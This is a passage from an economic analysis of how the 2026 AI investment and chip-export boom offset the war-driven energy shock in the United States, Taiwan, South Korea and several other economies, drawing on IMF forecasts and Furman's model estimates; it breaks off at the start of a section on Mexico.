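The IMF hardly changed its growth forecast for the United States during the war. In January, a month before the first strikes, it projected 2.4 percent growth for 2026, according to NTD's *IMF Raises 2026 US Growth Forecast to 2.4 Percent*. In April, July and October it projected 2.3 percent. Its forecast for 2027 rose by a tenth of a point each time, from 2.0 to 2.3 percent. The American economy grew 2.1 percent in 2025, so the IMF expects U.S. growth to rise slightly in 2026 while global growth slows.

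The Indian news agency IANS summarized the October report's reasons in *IMF sees US growth at 2.3 pc through 2027* (2026): strong consumption, fiscal policy, easy financial conditions, technology investment and the country's position as a net energy exporter. Energy exports and a loose budget would have supported growth even without data center construction.

### Energy exports and the budget

When oil prices rise, American drivers pay more for fuel, but much of that money goes to American producers and their shareholders. Foreign customers also pay more for American oil and gas. The country as a whole gains a little, although many households lose.

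In April, the IMF (2026) lowered its January forecast for growth over 2026 and 2027 combined by 0.2 percentage point for rich countries that import energy. It kept or raised its forecast for net energy exporters. The United States is a net energy exporter, so the war left little lost growth there for AI investment to offset.

Higher fuel prices still hurt the US economy somewhat. The IMF expects American consumer prices to rise 3.6 percent in 2026, up from 2.7 percent in 2025, which reduces what wages can buy. Inflation also makes it harder for the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, to lower interest rates. In April, IMF staff expected the Fed to cut rates gradually to about 3.1 percent by the end of 2027. In July, they assumed that rates adjusted for expected inflation would stay roughly level.

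The federal budget pushed growth up. IMF staff expected the US government deficit to widen by 0.7 percentage point in 2026, to 7.5 percent of GDP, mainly because of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a 2025 law that cut taxes. Extra tariff revenue covered part of the cost. If households and companies spent half of that 0.7 percent of GDP on American goods and services, they would add about 0.35 percentage point to growth, though the true share could be higher or lower. The war also added to public spending. Military spending grew at a double-digit rate in the third quarter, according to *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (Baker, 2026).

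Some AI investment may be a result of fiscal policy, because the 2025 law gives companies tax incentives to invest. A company that can deduct the full cost of a server in the year it buys it pays less tax that year and has more cash to buy another. The government cannot provide this support indefinitely, since IMF staff project that public debt will rise from 124 percent of GDP in 2025 to 142 percent in 2031. Georgieva said in October that the United States could not grow its way out of its debt without changing taxes or spending (Lawder, 2026, *IMF calls for US to cut deficits amid bond woes*).

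### AI investment in the quarterly figures

According to the figures available in April, the American economy grew at an annual rate of only 0.5 percent in the last quarter of 2025. A government shutdown had sharply reduced public spending. Companies kept spending heavily on technology, but IMF staff judged that imports had offset the effect of this spending on GDP.

The IMF reported in July that growth recovered to 2.1 percent in the first quarter of 2026, helped by business investment in equipment and intellectual property (which includes software and research) and by a rebound in government spending after the shutdown. This fell short of the 2.5 percent that IMF staff had forecast in April because of the surge in imports and softer consumer spending. Statisticians have since revised the 2.1 percent figure up to 2.5 percent.

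US growth rose from 2.2 percent in the second quarter of 2026 to 4.3 percent in the third, according to the second official estimate, published on 25 November in the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). The first estimate for the third quarter was 3.4 percent. Growth has been very uneven over the past two years. It was 4 percent in the second quarter of 2025 and 0.2 percent in the fourth, according to revised figures charted in Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026).

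In the first estimate for the third quarter, business investment rose at an annual rate of 12.7 percent, with information processing equipment up 37.4 percent, software up 9.6 percent and research and development up 7.5 percent, according to Wiseman (2026), in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*. Consumer spending rose 3.8 percent. Imports of chips and other AI goods weighed on growth, as Rainey (2026) noted in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*. The economist James Hamilton, in Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), found that inventories (goods that companies had produced but not yet sold) contributed most to the pickup in growth from the second quarter, more than AI investment did.

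Another official measure adds up household consumption and private investment in buildings, equipment and intellectual property, wherever the goods come from. It grew 5.8 percent in the third quarter, according to *Upward Revision in GDP, "Core GDP"* (Chinn, 2026). American buyers' spending therefore grew considerably faster than American output, and some of the difference went to foreign producers. Chinn also reported estimates that both measures grew 2.9 percent in the fourth quarter.

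If that fourth-quarter estimate is right, growth for all of 2026 will be about 2.5 percent. The IMF's October forecast of 2.3 percent, made before both third-quarter estimates, now looks slightly low.

### How much AI investment adds to American growth

IMF staff estimated that AI-related investment added 0.5 percentage point to US growth in 2025, about a quarter of the total. Other estimates vary widely. PYMNTS's *AI Now Responsible for a Third of US Economic Growth* reported in August 2026 that AI-related developments could account for about a third of growth. According to Reportify's *Most US Growth Now Rides on AI*, the Harvard economist Jason Furman said in 2025 that AI investment had made up nearly 92 percent of growth in the first half of that year.

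Furman's latest estimate is much lower. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, published on 9 November 2026, he calculates that building and equipping data centers had raised American GDP by about 0.3 percent by the third quarter of 2026. Including the stock market boom raises the estimate to about 0.6 percent.

Furman produced these figures with FRB/US, a 284-equation model of the American economy that Fed staff use for forecasting. He first measured how far spending on computers, communications equipment and data center construction had risen above its 2015–2022 trend. The excess began in mid-2024 and reached 1.3 percent of GDP by the third quarter of 2026. He then assumed that 75 percent of it went to imports: close to 90 percent for computers, 80 percent for communications equipment and about 10 percent for construction. The model estimates how the remaining domestic spending affects incomes,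 prices and interest rates relative to an economy without the boom.

A quarter of 1.3 percent is 0.33 percent, almost the same as the model's estimate, so the indirect effects must roughly cancel out. Builders and electricians spend their wages, which raises output, but the Fed responds to the extra demand with higher interest rates, which lowers investment elsewhere. An economy with idle workers could have gained more, but Furman stresses that the boom came when the economy was already at what the Fed considers full employment, with inflation above target.

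The table restates Furman's figures on several bases. The last column shows each effect's average contribution to annual growth, calculated by dividing the effect by the two and a quarter years since the boom began.

| Basis | Effect by third quarter of 2026 (% of GDP) | Average contribution to growth (points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Spending above trend, including imports | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| Spending above trend, with 75% imported | 0.33 | 0.14 |
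| Spending above trend, with 90% imported | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Furman's model, data centers only | 0.3 | 0.13 |
| Furman's model, with the stock market boom | 0.6 | 0.27 |

The IMF's 0.5 point for 2025 is close to the first row and well above the others, probably because it either includes imports or covers more kinds of investment than Furman does. Furman's 0.3 percent measures how much larger the economy has become since mid-2024, whereas the IMF's number measures growth in a single year. On a yearly basis, Furman's estimate for data centers is about a quarter of the IMF's.

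These averages understate the current pace. Furman expects the excess spending to reach 1.6 percent of GDP by the end of 2026. A rise from 1.3 to 1.6 percent in one quarter would be about twice as fast as the average so far. If the excess then stayed at 1.6 percent, GDP would be 0.45 percent higher by the end of 2028 than without the boom, so the further gain over two years would be small.

Furman's earlier figure of 92 percent is so high partly because it compares spending that includes imports with growth that excludes them, and partly because growth was weak in early 2025. A contribution of 1 percentage point is 91 percent of growth when the economy grows 1.1 percent, but only 23 percent when it grows 4.3 percent. AI investment's share of growth can therefore change sharply even when the investment rises steadily.

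### Whether the effect is close to zero

Some evidence suggests that AI investment adds almost nothing to American GDP once imports are subtracted. IMF staff took this view of the last quarter of 2025. Hamilton made a milder claim about the third quarter of 2026, that AI investment contributed a lot but its net effect was "more modest" because so much of the spending went on imports. Furman writes that trade data suggest an import share above 75 percent, which would bring the effect closer to zero. If 90 percent were imported, as in the table, AI investment would directly add only about 0.06 percentage points a year.

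Imported chips cancel out of American GDP rather than reduce it, as the example of the $100 data center shows. But the boom can reduce American output by displacing other investment, and Baker describes two ways this can happen. First, AI companies borrow heavily, which may have raised interest rates for everyone else. The yield on ten-year government bonds rose about 1 percentage point in a year, and many economists blame AI spending for most of the rise, though Baker is unsure. Second, AI companies compete with other businesses for workers and parts. Businesses in several regions report that they cannot find construction workers, and computer prices, which used to fall, rose at an annual rate of 13.1 percent in the third quarter.

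Other investment has been weak. By Furman's figures, private investment excluding computers, communications equipment and data centers fell from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent. Over the past year, cost-adjusted construction spending fell 22 percent for factories and 13 percent each for offices and warehouses. Housing investment fell at an annual rate of 3.3 percent in the third quarter and has fallen in six of the past seven quarters.

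The drop in other investment equals 0.7 percent of GDP, more than twice the boost from data centers estimated in Furman's model. AI did not necessarily cause most of the drop, because high mortgage rates hurt housing, inflation keeps interest rates up independently of AI, and deportations make construction harder by removing workers. Furman's model already includes the effect of higher interest rates, but a model of the whole economy is less suited to capturing local shortages of electricians. If those shortages displaced domestic investment worth 0.3 percent of GDP, building data centers would have a net effect on GDP of about zero.

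Other omissions may lead Furman to understate the effect of AI investment on American GDP. He does not count software, which depends mainly on programmers' work and probably has a much lower import content than servers. He also leaves out power stations and grids built for data centers, though construction in the power sector, including oil and gas, rose 6 percent over the past year. A small positive effect on GDP therefore seems more likely than none, but the import share and the displaced investment are too uncertain to rule out zero.

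### Share prices and consumer spending

Bivens, an economist at the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, says AI could be keeping the American economy out of recession through direct investment and through spending by shareholders who feel richer. These shareholders may sell a few shares, borrow against them or save less of their salaries because their retirement accounts have grown.

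Suppose rising share prices add $5 trillion to household wealth, and people spend an extra 3 cents a year for each dollar gained. They would spend $150 billion more a year, or a little over 0.4 percent of American GDP. Some of the money would go on imports, and higher interest rates would discourage other spending, so GDP would rise by less than that.

Seven companies involved in the AI buildout account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, according to Furman. Their value more than tripled, while the rest of the market rose by about half. In his model, the stock market boom adds about 0.3 percent to GDP, as much as the data centers do after imported chips are subtracted, and lowers the unemployment rate by a further 0.2 percentage point or so. Shareholders spend much of their extra money on services such as health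 care and restaurants, which employ people in the United States.

Baker goes further and attributes the strong growth in consumption to stock gains, but Furman's estimate doesn't support such a large role. Consumer spending makes up about two-thirds of GDP, so a 3.8 percent rise adds roughly 2.5 points to the annual growth rate for that quarter. Furman estimates that the stock market boom has added only about 0.3 percent to GDP in more than two years, or 0.13 point a year. Tax cuts and rising incomes must explain much more of the spending, unless the model badly underestimates how much shareholders spend from their gains.

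Like investment, the wealth effect has to keep growing to add to growth every year. A fall in AI share prices would reverse it.

### Productivity

So far AI has mostly affected the American economy by increasing demand. It could have a larger and more lasting effect by raising productivity, the amount people produce per hour of work, but there is still little evidence of such a gain.

*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a review by Fed economists (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), concludes that most of the pickup in American productivity growth in recent years probably comes from factors that predate generative AI. The economists found that a growing number of companies use AI, though most use it lightly or not at all. They expect large gains eventually. According to a July note from the Federal Reserve (2026), financial markets respond strongly to AI news, but output and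 employment data show few signs of a broad transformation.

Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford University, is more optimistic. In February he argued that a productivity takeoff had begun, after productivity growth doubled in 2025 (Ma, 2026). He and two colleagues had earlier described the productivity J-curve. When a new technology arrives, companies spend time and money training staff and reorganizing work. Statisticians count those costs at once but miss much of what the companies are building, so measured productivity first dips and then climbs. Economists at the New York Fed (2026) used the same idea to explain why AI can raise prices during the transition even as it expands what the economy can eventually produce.

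A good year for productivity doesn't prove that AI has started to raise it. Productivity is output divided by hours worked, and IMF staff noted in April that strong American growth had come with weak employment growth. If output grows 2 percent while hours stay flat, measured productivity rises 2 percent whatever the reason. The reason might be AI, or companies might be getting more from existing staff because fewer new workers are available.

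*AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), a survey of executives at American companies, points to real but modest gains from AI. Many companies had adopted it, though not deeply, and executives reported higher productivity, but measured gains lagged behind the gains they perceived. Most of the benefit seemed to come from innovation and higher demand rather than lower costs. Economists disagree about how large the gains will be. In *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (Wells, 2026), Brynjolfsson sees the potential for "massive productivity gains," while the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu, in a 2024 article, found it hard to arrive at very large gains for the whole economy.

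This uncertainty helps explain why the IMF's forecast assumes no extra productivity boost from AI. The forecast includes productivity gains that have already happened, whatever their cause, and in July IMF staff listed "productivity strength" among the supports for American growth. A further gain would depend on how quickly companies learn to use AI, which nobody can yet estimate well.

Furman also leaves out AI's effect on productivity. He sees early signs of a small increase but calls them "debatable and not large." If AI has already made American workers more productive, his 0.6 percent figure understates AI's total effect on GDP.

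## Taiwan and South Korea: chip exports against imported energy

Much of what American companies spend on imported servers and chips goes to Taiwan and South Korea. The IMF expects both economies to grow faster in 2026 than in 2025, despite a 41 percent rise in the oil price. Both are heavily exposed to that rise because they import nearly all their energy, and before the war much of their oil came from the Gulf.

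### Forecasts and results

| | South Korea (%) | Taiwan (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in 2025 | 1.1 | 8.8 |
| IMF forecast for 2026, April | 1.9 | 5.2 |
| IMF forecast for 2026, July | 2.6 | – |
| IMF forecast for 2026, October | 3.3 | 10.7 |
| IMF forecast for 2027, October | 2.8 | 4.3 |

The IMF raised its Korean forecast by 0.7 percentage point in July and again in October. At their July briefing, IMF staff attributed the first increase to exports of AI hardware and to investment. According to the October report, foreign demand for Korean chips "supersedes the negative impact of the war" (quoted in IANS, *AI boom splits world economy into winners, losers*, 2026).

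South Korea's economy grew at an annualized rate of 7.5 percent in the first quarter, far above the 1.8 percent that IMF staff had projected in April. Axios' *AI is creating economic winners, says IMF* (2026) attributed this to chip exports, which outweighed Korea's dependence on Middle Eastern energy. An annualized rate shows how much an economy would grow if it kept up the quarter's pace for a year, so it can make one good quarter look exceptional. Within the quarter itself, Korean output rose 1.8 percent, after shrinking slightly in the previous quarter.

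South Korea's quarterly growth slowed to 0.6 percent in the second quarter and picked up to 1.0 percent in the third, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's real GDP grows 1.0 pct on quarter in Q3* (2026). The Bank of Korea had forecast 0.3 percent for the third quarter. Lee (2026) reported in *Chip exports drive Korea's Q3 growth to 1%, triple BOK forecast* that, according to a bank official, growth for the whole year could reach 4 percent if output rises at least 1.4 percent in the fourth quarter. The IMF's forecast of 3.3 percent already looks too low. The quarterly figures imply annual growth of about 3.5 percent even if output stays flat in the fourth quarter, and output would have to fall by about 1 percent to bring annual growth down to the IMF's forecast.

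The IMF underestimated Taiwan's growth by much more. Between April and October, it raised its 2026 forecast by 5.5 percentage points, to the highest rate in the Asia-Pacific region (黃, *IMF報告揭台灣今年GDP成長率高居亞太之冠 AI熱潮成關鍵推手*, 2026). Taiwan's third-quarter output was 14.36 percent higher than a year earlier (EconoTimes, *Taiwan GDP Grows 14.36% as AI Demand Lifts Third-Quarter Output*, 2026). On 27 November, the Taiwanese statistics office raised its 2026 forecast from 11.05 to 13.28 percent, which would be the fastest growth since 1978 (EconoTimes, *Taiwan Raises 2026 Real GDP Forecast to 13.28% on AI Demand*, 2026).

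Forecasters disagree about how sharply Taiwan's growth will slow in 2027. The IMF's forecast of 4.3 percent is the lowest of several. The Asian Development Bank expects 5 percent (김, 2026, *IMF, 韓 성장률 3.3%로 상향*), and Taiwan's statistics office now expects 6.51 percent. The IMF's record here is poor, since in April it forecast that growth would slow from 8.8 percent to 5.2 percent this year. The stronger 2026 figures also make its 2027 forecast hard to interpret, because if Taiwan grows 13.28 percent this year, it would need only 1.9 percent growth in 2027 to reach the output the IMF projected for that year in October.

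Some slowdown is nevertheless very likely, because exports, like AI investment itself, add to growth only while they keep rising.

### Who sells AI hardware and who buys it

Taiwan and Korea supply 62 percent of the world's net trade in AI computing hardware, according to the October report, and China and the United States are the main buyers.

Net trade is a country's exports minus its imports. Using it avoids double counting when a component crosses several borders before reaching a data center. A Korean memory chip may go to Taiwan, where a factory mounts it beside a processor, and then to the United States inside a server. Gross exports would include the chip twice, once as a Korean export and again as part of a Taiwanese one. In Taiwan's net trade, the cost of importing the chip is subtracted from the value of the exported server.

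The IMF's July update used eleven customs codes to identify AI hardware. They cover computer processing and storage units and their parts, processors, memory chips, and the machines that make chips and flat-panel screens. The codes don't separate hardware by use, so the totals include some trade unrelated to AI, such as memory for ordinary laptops and servers that run company payrolls. AI presumably accounts for most of the recent growth.

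Few countries could quickly replace Taiwan and South Korea as chip suppliers. TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips to other companies' designs, has a near-monopoly on the most advanced processors used for AI, according to FocusEconomics' *Asian Exports Outlook*. Taiwan's exports of information and communication technology rose nearly 90 percent in 2025, and the United States overtook China as its largest customer. Korea specializes in memory chips. AMRO, a regional economic surveillance organization, warns in *Tariffs, Tech Controls, and Techno-nationalism* (2026) that the dominance of memory in Korea's exports makes its economy highly sensitive to the technology cycle.

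The World Trade Organization (WTO) estimates that trade in the chips, servers and other goods needed for AI infrastructure rose 67 percent in the first half of 2026 and provided almost half the growth in world goods trade. It expects these goods to make up 15 percent of world trade in 2026, nearly twice their 2025 share, according to 潘 (2026), in *全球经济复苏悄然“踩刹车”，AI撑起半壁贸易增量*.

### Why higher chip prices barely raise real GDP

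The October report says net trade in AI hardware has risen "exponentially" relative to world GDP, mainly because of higher prices rather than larger volumes. Korea's memory chips are the best example.

Memory chips hold the data that processors need, and AI servers use a great deal of memory. Many memory chips are close substitutes for a rival's product, so they have something like a market price. New factories take years to build, so manufacturers cannot produce much more memory when AI companies all want more at once. The price then rises until some customers buy less or none.

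Suppose Korea exports 100 chips at $10 each in one year and 105 chips at $20 each in the next. Its export income rises 110 percent, from $1,000 to $2,100. Chip production in real GDP rises only 5 percent, because real GDP is calculated using the same chip price for both years.

The country is still much better off, because it can buy more with each chip. At the IMF's oil prices, a barrel cost about $68 in 2025 and $96 in 2026. In the example, Korea had to sell 6.8 chips to buy a barrel in the first year but only 4.8 in the second. Korea's terms of trade against oil would improve as long as chip prices rose by more than the 41 percent increase in the oil price.

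Real gross domestic income (GDI) includes this gain because it measures what a country can buy with its output. It grows faster than real GDP when export prices rise faster than import prices. Xinhua reported that Korea's real GDI in the third quarter was 18.8 percent higher than a year earlier, its fastest growth since 1977. Quarterly growth rates imply that real GDP rose about 3.3 percent over the same period. The difference of about 15 percentage points came from better terms of trade, even after the higher cost of imported oil.

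Higher income can raise real GDP later if people spend it at home. A chipmaker may order a new factory, its employees may spend their bonuses, and the government may spend the extra tax revenue. So far Korea appears to have saved most of the windfall. The IMF expects Korea's current-account surplus, the amount by which a country's income from abroad exceeds its payments abroad, to jump from 6.5 percent of GDP in 2025 to 18.8 percent in 2026. Korea lends or invests this surplus abroad.

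Taiwan's current-account surplus rises only from 20.0 to 22.0 percent of GDP in the IMF's forecast, but its real GDP grows more than three times as fast as Korea's. Taiwan must therefore be producing far more hardware, not just charging more for it. It assembles servers as well as making processors, and a server factory can add production lines faster than a memory company can build a plant. Taiwan also buys memory from Korea, so some of Korea's gain from higher prices is a cost to Taiwan.

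The IMF's finding about prices therefore applies much better to Korea than to Taiwan. FocusEconomics' *What is AI doing to East Asian trade?* also found that both volumes and prices mattered across the region's chip exporters. Manufacturing output had grown at constant prices, so volumes had risen, while tight supply pushed up prices.

The share of the boom attributed to higher prices also depends on how statisticians treat quality. If a new processor costs twice as much as its predecessor and does twice the work, they can record a doubling of either price or output. National accountants try to adjust for quality, whereas the whole increase would appear as a price rise in a trade figure based on the number or weight of chips. This difference in methods could explain part of the gap between the IMF's account of world trade and Taiwan's double-digit real growth.

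World trade totals support the IMF's broader point. UN Trade and Development (UNCTAD) estimates that AI hardware added 6.8 percentage points to growth in world goods trade in the first half of 2026, 潘 reported. If AI hardware accounted for almost half of the growth, as in the WTO's estimate, the value of goods trade grew by about 14 percent. The WTO expects the volume of goods trade to grow only 3.9 percent this year. Higher oil prices explain some of the difference, but UNCTAD warns that strong growth in value hides weak volumes.

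Price gains are easier to lose than production gains. FocusEconomics expects chip prices to fall once the factories now under construction open, as they have after earlier upswings. If memory prices halved while Korea shipped the same number of chips, its export income would fall, though its real GDP would not at first.

### The extra energy bill and the extra export income

Korea imports about 1 billion barrels of crude a year and Taiwan about 310 million. At the IMF's prices, each barrel costs about $28 more in 2026 than in 2025. Korea also buys about 46 million tonnes of liquefied natural gas a year and Taiwan about 23 million. A tonne cost roughly $570 in 2025. A 40 percent increase for the whole year, slightly less than the rise in Asian prices by July, would add about $230 per tonne.

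The table compares the resulting energy bills with the change in each country's current-account surplus. The dollar amounts are rough estimates that combine the IMF's surplus forecasts with each country's GDP. For 2025, GDP is $1.87 trillion for Korea and $0.9 trillion for Taiwan. For 2026, Korea's GDP is $2.07 trillion, based on the finance ministry's expectation that national income will reach $40,000 a person, and Taiwan's is its 2025 GDP plus 10.7 percent.

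| Billion dollars | South Korea | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|
| Extra cost of crude oil in 2026 | 28 | 9 |
| Extra cost of natural gas | 11 | 5 |
| **Extra energy bill** | **39** | **14** |
| Current-account surplus, 2025 | 120 | 180 |
| Current-account surplus, 2026 | 390 | 220 |
| Change in surplus | +270 | +40 |
| **Implied gain apart from oil and gas** | **309** | **54** |

The surplus is what remains after paying for energy, so the gain on everything else equals the change in the surplus plus the extra cost of energy. For every extra dollar spent on oil and gas, that gain is about $8 for Korea and about $4 for Taiwan.

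Chips and servers probably account for nearly all of this gain. The economist Chivakul, quoted by WealthBriefingAsia, found that surging surpluses in Korea, Singapore and Taiwan hid the fact that most other export industries did fairly poorly. Gross income from chip exports must have risen by more than the table shows, because Taiwan and South Korea also spent more on imported machines and components.

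The energy bill estimates could easily be wrong by a third. They assume that each country bought as much fuel as usual, and they leave out coal and the oil products that chemical plants use. Korea's refineries also export gasoline and diesel, and higher prices for those fuels offset part of the country's energy bill. Even if the bill were twice as large, the gain from other trade would exceed it in both countries.

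The gain in chip export revenue is much larger than the increase in the energy import bill. The extra revenue helps a country outbid others for scarce fuel cargoes, though it cannot keep factories running if fuel is unavailable. Crude oil was one of the two main causes of the rise in Korea's import volume in the third quarter, so its refineries could evidently still buy it. Asian economies as a whole adapted to the disruption better than the IMF had expected, according to Morningstar's *Asia's Uneven Economic Resilience Faces Stress Tests, IMF Says* (2026).

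### Value created in supplier countries

Chipmakers import silicon wafers, chemicals and gases, and server makers import circuit boards, cables and cooling equipment, so part of their export income goes to other countries.

IMF staff found in the October report that when South Korea and Taiwan export more computers, electronics and optical products, value added (the income left after a producer pays for its inputs) also rises in nearby manufacturing hubs and exporters of raw materials, 김 reported. The offset therefore reaches some countries that sell little AI hardware of their own.

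Foreign suppliers gain much less when export revenue rises because of higher prices rather than higher volumes. Suppose a chipmaker earns $100 from exports and spends $30 of it on foreign inputs. If it sells 10 percent more chips at the old price, it needs 10 percent more inputs, so $3 of the extra $10 goes to foreign suppliers. If it sells the same number of chips for 10 percent more, it needs no extra inputs and can keep the whole $10, unless its suppliers can raise their own prices.

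Economists usually estimate spillovers from input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other. A simple version of the method assumes that foreign suppliers always receive the same share of export income, $30 out of every $100 in the example. In a memory price boom, this would overstate suppliers' income by including money that the chipmakers kept. Suppliers to Taiwan, where volumes have grown more, probably receive a larger share of the extra income than suppliers to Korea.

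High chip prices also benefit equipment makers, because they encourage chip companies to expand using machines that come largely from Japan, the Netherlands and the United States. Korean investment in equipment rose 4.1 percent in the third quarter, led by chipmaking machines, and imports of those machines rose too. Companies base this spending on what they expect to earn over several years, so a price boom can increase orders for foreign machines even while chip output barely changes.

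### Who gains inside each economy

Korea's recovery is narrow. In the third quarter, manufacturing output rose 2.0 percent and services output only 0.2 percent. Manufacturing makes up a little more than a quarter of the Korean economy, so it contributed over half of third-quarter growth. Services, which employ most Korean workers, contributed about a tenth.

홍 (2026) reported in *반도체 호조에 3분기 경제성장률 1.0% '깜짝 성장'* that household consumption fell 0.2 percent, its weakest result since early 2022. Koreans spent less on cars, appliances, restaurants and financial services. Jun (2026) also reported in *IMF raises Korea's growth forecast to 3.3%* that the recovery had not broadly reached households.

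The same figures complicate the claim that chip exports drove growth in the quarter. Export volumes rose 2.3 percent, but imports rose 2.4 percent, and net exports added only 0.1 percentage point to growth. Domestic demand added the other 0.9 point, including 0.4 from equipment investment and 0.3 from government consumption. 홍 also reported that the government contributed 0.8 point, after subtracting 0.5 in the second quarter, while the private sector's contribution fell from 1.1 points to 0.2.

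Chips still matter to domestic demand, since much of the equipment investment went into making them and chip profits bring in tax revenue. But a large part of the quarter's growth came from public spending, including higher health insurance payments, and might have occurred even without the AI boom.

The main winners in Korea are the chip companies, their shareholders (many of them foreign) and employees whose bonuses depend on profits. A higher chip price creates few jobs directly, because a company needs no extra workers to sell the same chip for more. National income per person, at $40,000, is an average, so it can rise steeply while most people's pay hardly changes.

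Households outside the chip industry pay more for energy and for loans. The Bank of Korea raised interest rates in July and again in August, to 3.00 percent, because growth was strong and inflation was high. A restaurant owner with a loan therefore pays more interest partly because of the chip boom, even though the boom has brought the restaurant few new customers.

In Taiwan the boom appears to reach further into the domestic economy, though perhaps not much further into household budgets. Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan economic growth in 2026 to be highest in 39 years* (2026) reports that the Chung-Hua Institution for Economic Research, a Taiwanese think tank, attributed this year's growth to domestic demand as well as exports. But domestic demand includes business investment, such as a chip company's new plant, which can grow even if households spend no more. The statistics office singled out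 private investment when it raised its forecast in November.

In November, the Taiwan Institute of Economic Research raised its estimate of Taiwan's 2026 growth to 12.34 percent but found the gains concentrated among AI-related suppliers, according to EconoTimes' *TIER Raises Taiwan's 2026 GDP Estimate to 12.34% on AI Demand* (2026). The IMF expects prices to rise 2.0 percent in Taiwan this year, compared with 2.7 percent in Korea, although Taiwan's inflation rate had reached 2.73 percent by September.

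A large export surplus often strengthens a country's currency, which makes imported fuel cheaper but hurts other exporters. Taiwan's dollar instead fell 2 percent between July and 21 October while foreign investors were selling Taiwanese shares, EconoTimes reported, and this made oil slightly more expensive for Taiwanese buyers.

Economists at the IMF and World Bank meetings in October urged Taiwan to use the boom to diversify its economy, according to Focus Taiwan's *Economists see AI boom sustaining Taiwan growth, urge diversification* (2026). The IMF has given similar advice to Asia as a whole, and warned that the technology boom had exposed weaknesses in the region's labor markets, including skills gaps, as China Daily's *Asia-Pacific urged to ready workers for AI* (2026) reported. Korea could start diversifying within the chip industry by moving from memory into processors and other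 more specialized chips. The obstacles AMRO identified are a shortage of chip designers, weak cooperation between companies and universities, and underdeveloped small suppliers.

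## Partial offsets: Malaysia, Thailand, Vietnam, Mexico, China and India

AI hardware is one of several sources of growth in Malaysia, Thailand, Vietnam, Mexico and China, which depend on it less than Taiwan and South Korea do. India exports hardly any. Between April and October, the IMF raised its 2026 growth forecasts for most of these six economies, but not always because of AI.

| IMF forecast for 2026 growth (%) | April | July | October |
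|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | 4.7 | 4.7 | 5.2 |
| Thailand | 1.5 | 1.9 | – |
| Vietnam | 7.1 | 7.5 | 8.4 |
| Mexico | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| China | 4.4 | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| India (fiscal year from April 2026) | 6.5 | 6.4 | 7.0 |

### Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam

Malaysia's main role in the chip industry is packaging. Factories in Taiwan and elsewhere etch circuits onto silicon wafers. Plants in Malaysia then cut the wafers into chips, mount them in casings with electrical connections and test them. By a common estimate, Malaysia does about 13 percent of this work worldwide. It also hosts many new data centers, especially in Johor, the state next to Singapore.

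A data center adds to Malaysian GDP through local construction work and, once it is running, through exports when foreign customers rent its computers. The World Bank found that net exports, particularly of electronics and IT services, were the main reason Malaysia grew faster than expected in early 2026, according to Xinhua's *World Bank lifts Malaysia's 2026 growth forecast to 5.1 pct* (2026). Growth reached 5.4 percent in the first quarter and 6 percent in the second.

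Malaysia's economy beat forecasts because of AI exports, but most of the growth that forecasters had already expected comes from spending by households and companies. The World Bank still expects this domestic demand to be the main driver of growth this year.

The IMF kept its growth forecast for Malaysia at 4.7 percent in July, as The Star's *Riding on AI boom* (2026) noted, and raised it to 5.2 percent only in October, despite the country's strong start to the year. The new forecast may still be too low. The economy grew 5.5 percent in the first nine months, according to The Star's *Malaysia on track to exceed 2026 GDP growth forecast* (2026), so full-year growth would reach 5.2 percent even if fourth-quarter growth slowed to 4.3 percent.

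Malaysia is less exposed to expensive fuel than most of Asia. It imports crude oil but exports liquefied natural gas, which the war has also made more expensive. The government subsidizes fuel, and inflation was only 2 percent in May. The subsidies protect household spending, but The Star expected their cost to soar. Malaysia therefore had less lost growth to offset than South Korea did.

Thailand is much more exposed. It imports roughly a million barrels of crude a day, so at the IMF's prices its oil bill rises by about $10 billion in 2026, or a little under 2 percent of GDP. It is also one of the four largest net exporters of AI hardware, even though it makes no advanced processors. Thai factories produce a large share of the world's hard disk drives, which data centers use for cheap storage, and the IMF counts storage units as AI hardware.

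In July the IMF attributed its higher Thai forecast first to emergency government spending and then to technology exports and investment. Lawder listed Thailand among the hardware suppliers with upgrades in October. Growth of around 2 percent is still slow for an emerging economy. Thai households are heavily indebted, and hard disk exports do little to help them afford higher fuel prices.

The IMF raised its growth projection for Vietnam by 1.3 percentage points in six months, the largest upgrade of the six countries. Vietnamese factories assemble phones, computers and other electronics, and some package chips. IMF staff said in July that technology exports had exceeded their expectations and were adding to strong domestic demand.

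Some of Vietnam's export growth is unrelated to AI. American companies have replaced many Chinese goods with goods from Taiwan, Vietnam and Mexico, as the IMF described in April. When an American store buys laptops from Vietnam instead of China, Vietnam's exports rise but world output hardly changes, because China loses the sale. Only extra demand for electronics can offset part of the energy shock for the world as a whole.

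Vietnam imports much of its fuel, and one of its two large refineries, Nghi Son, depends on Kuwaiti crude that normally ships through the closed strait. Its economy is growing 8 percent a year, so it also needs more fuel each year. The IMF's upgrade therefore suggests that exports and domestic demand together have outweighed a considerable energy cost, though it doesn't show how much each contributed.

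### Why server assembly adds little to Mexico's GDP

Mexico sold more than $60.4 billion of servers to American data centers in the first half of 2026. It supplied 34.5 percent of US server imports, just behind Taiwan's 36 percent, according to figures from the bank Banamex in Mexico News Daily's *Mexico moves past Taiwan as the top AI server exporter* (2026). The Taiwanese manufacturers Foxconn and Inventec are expanding in Mexico. Yet the IMF expects the Mexican economy to grow only 1.5 percent in 2026, slightly less than it expected in April.

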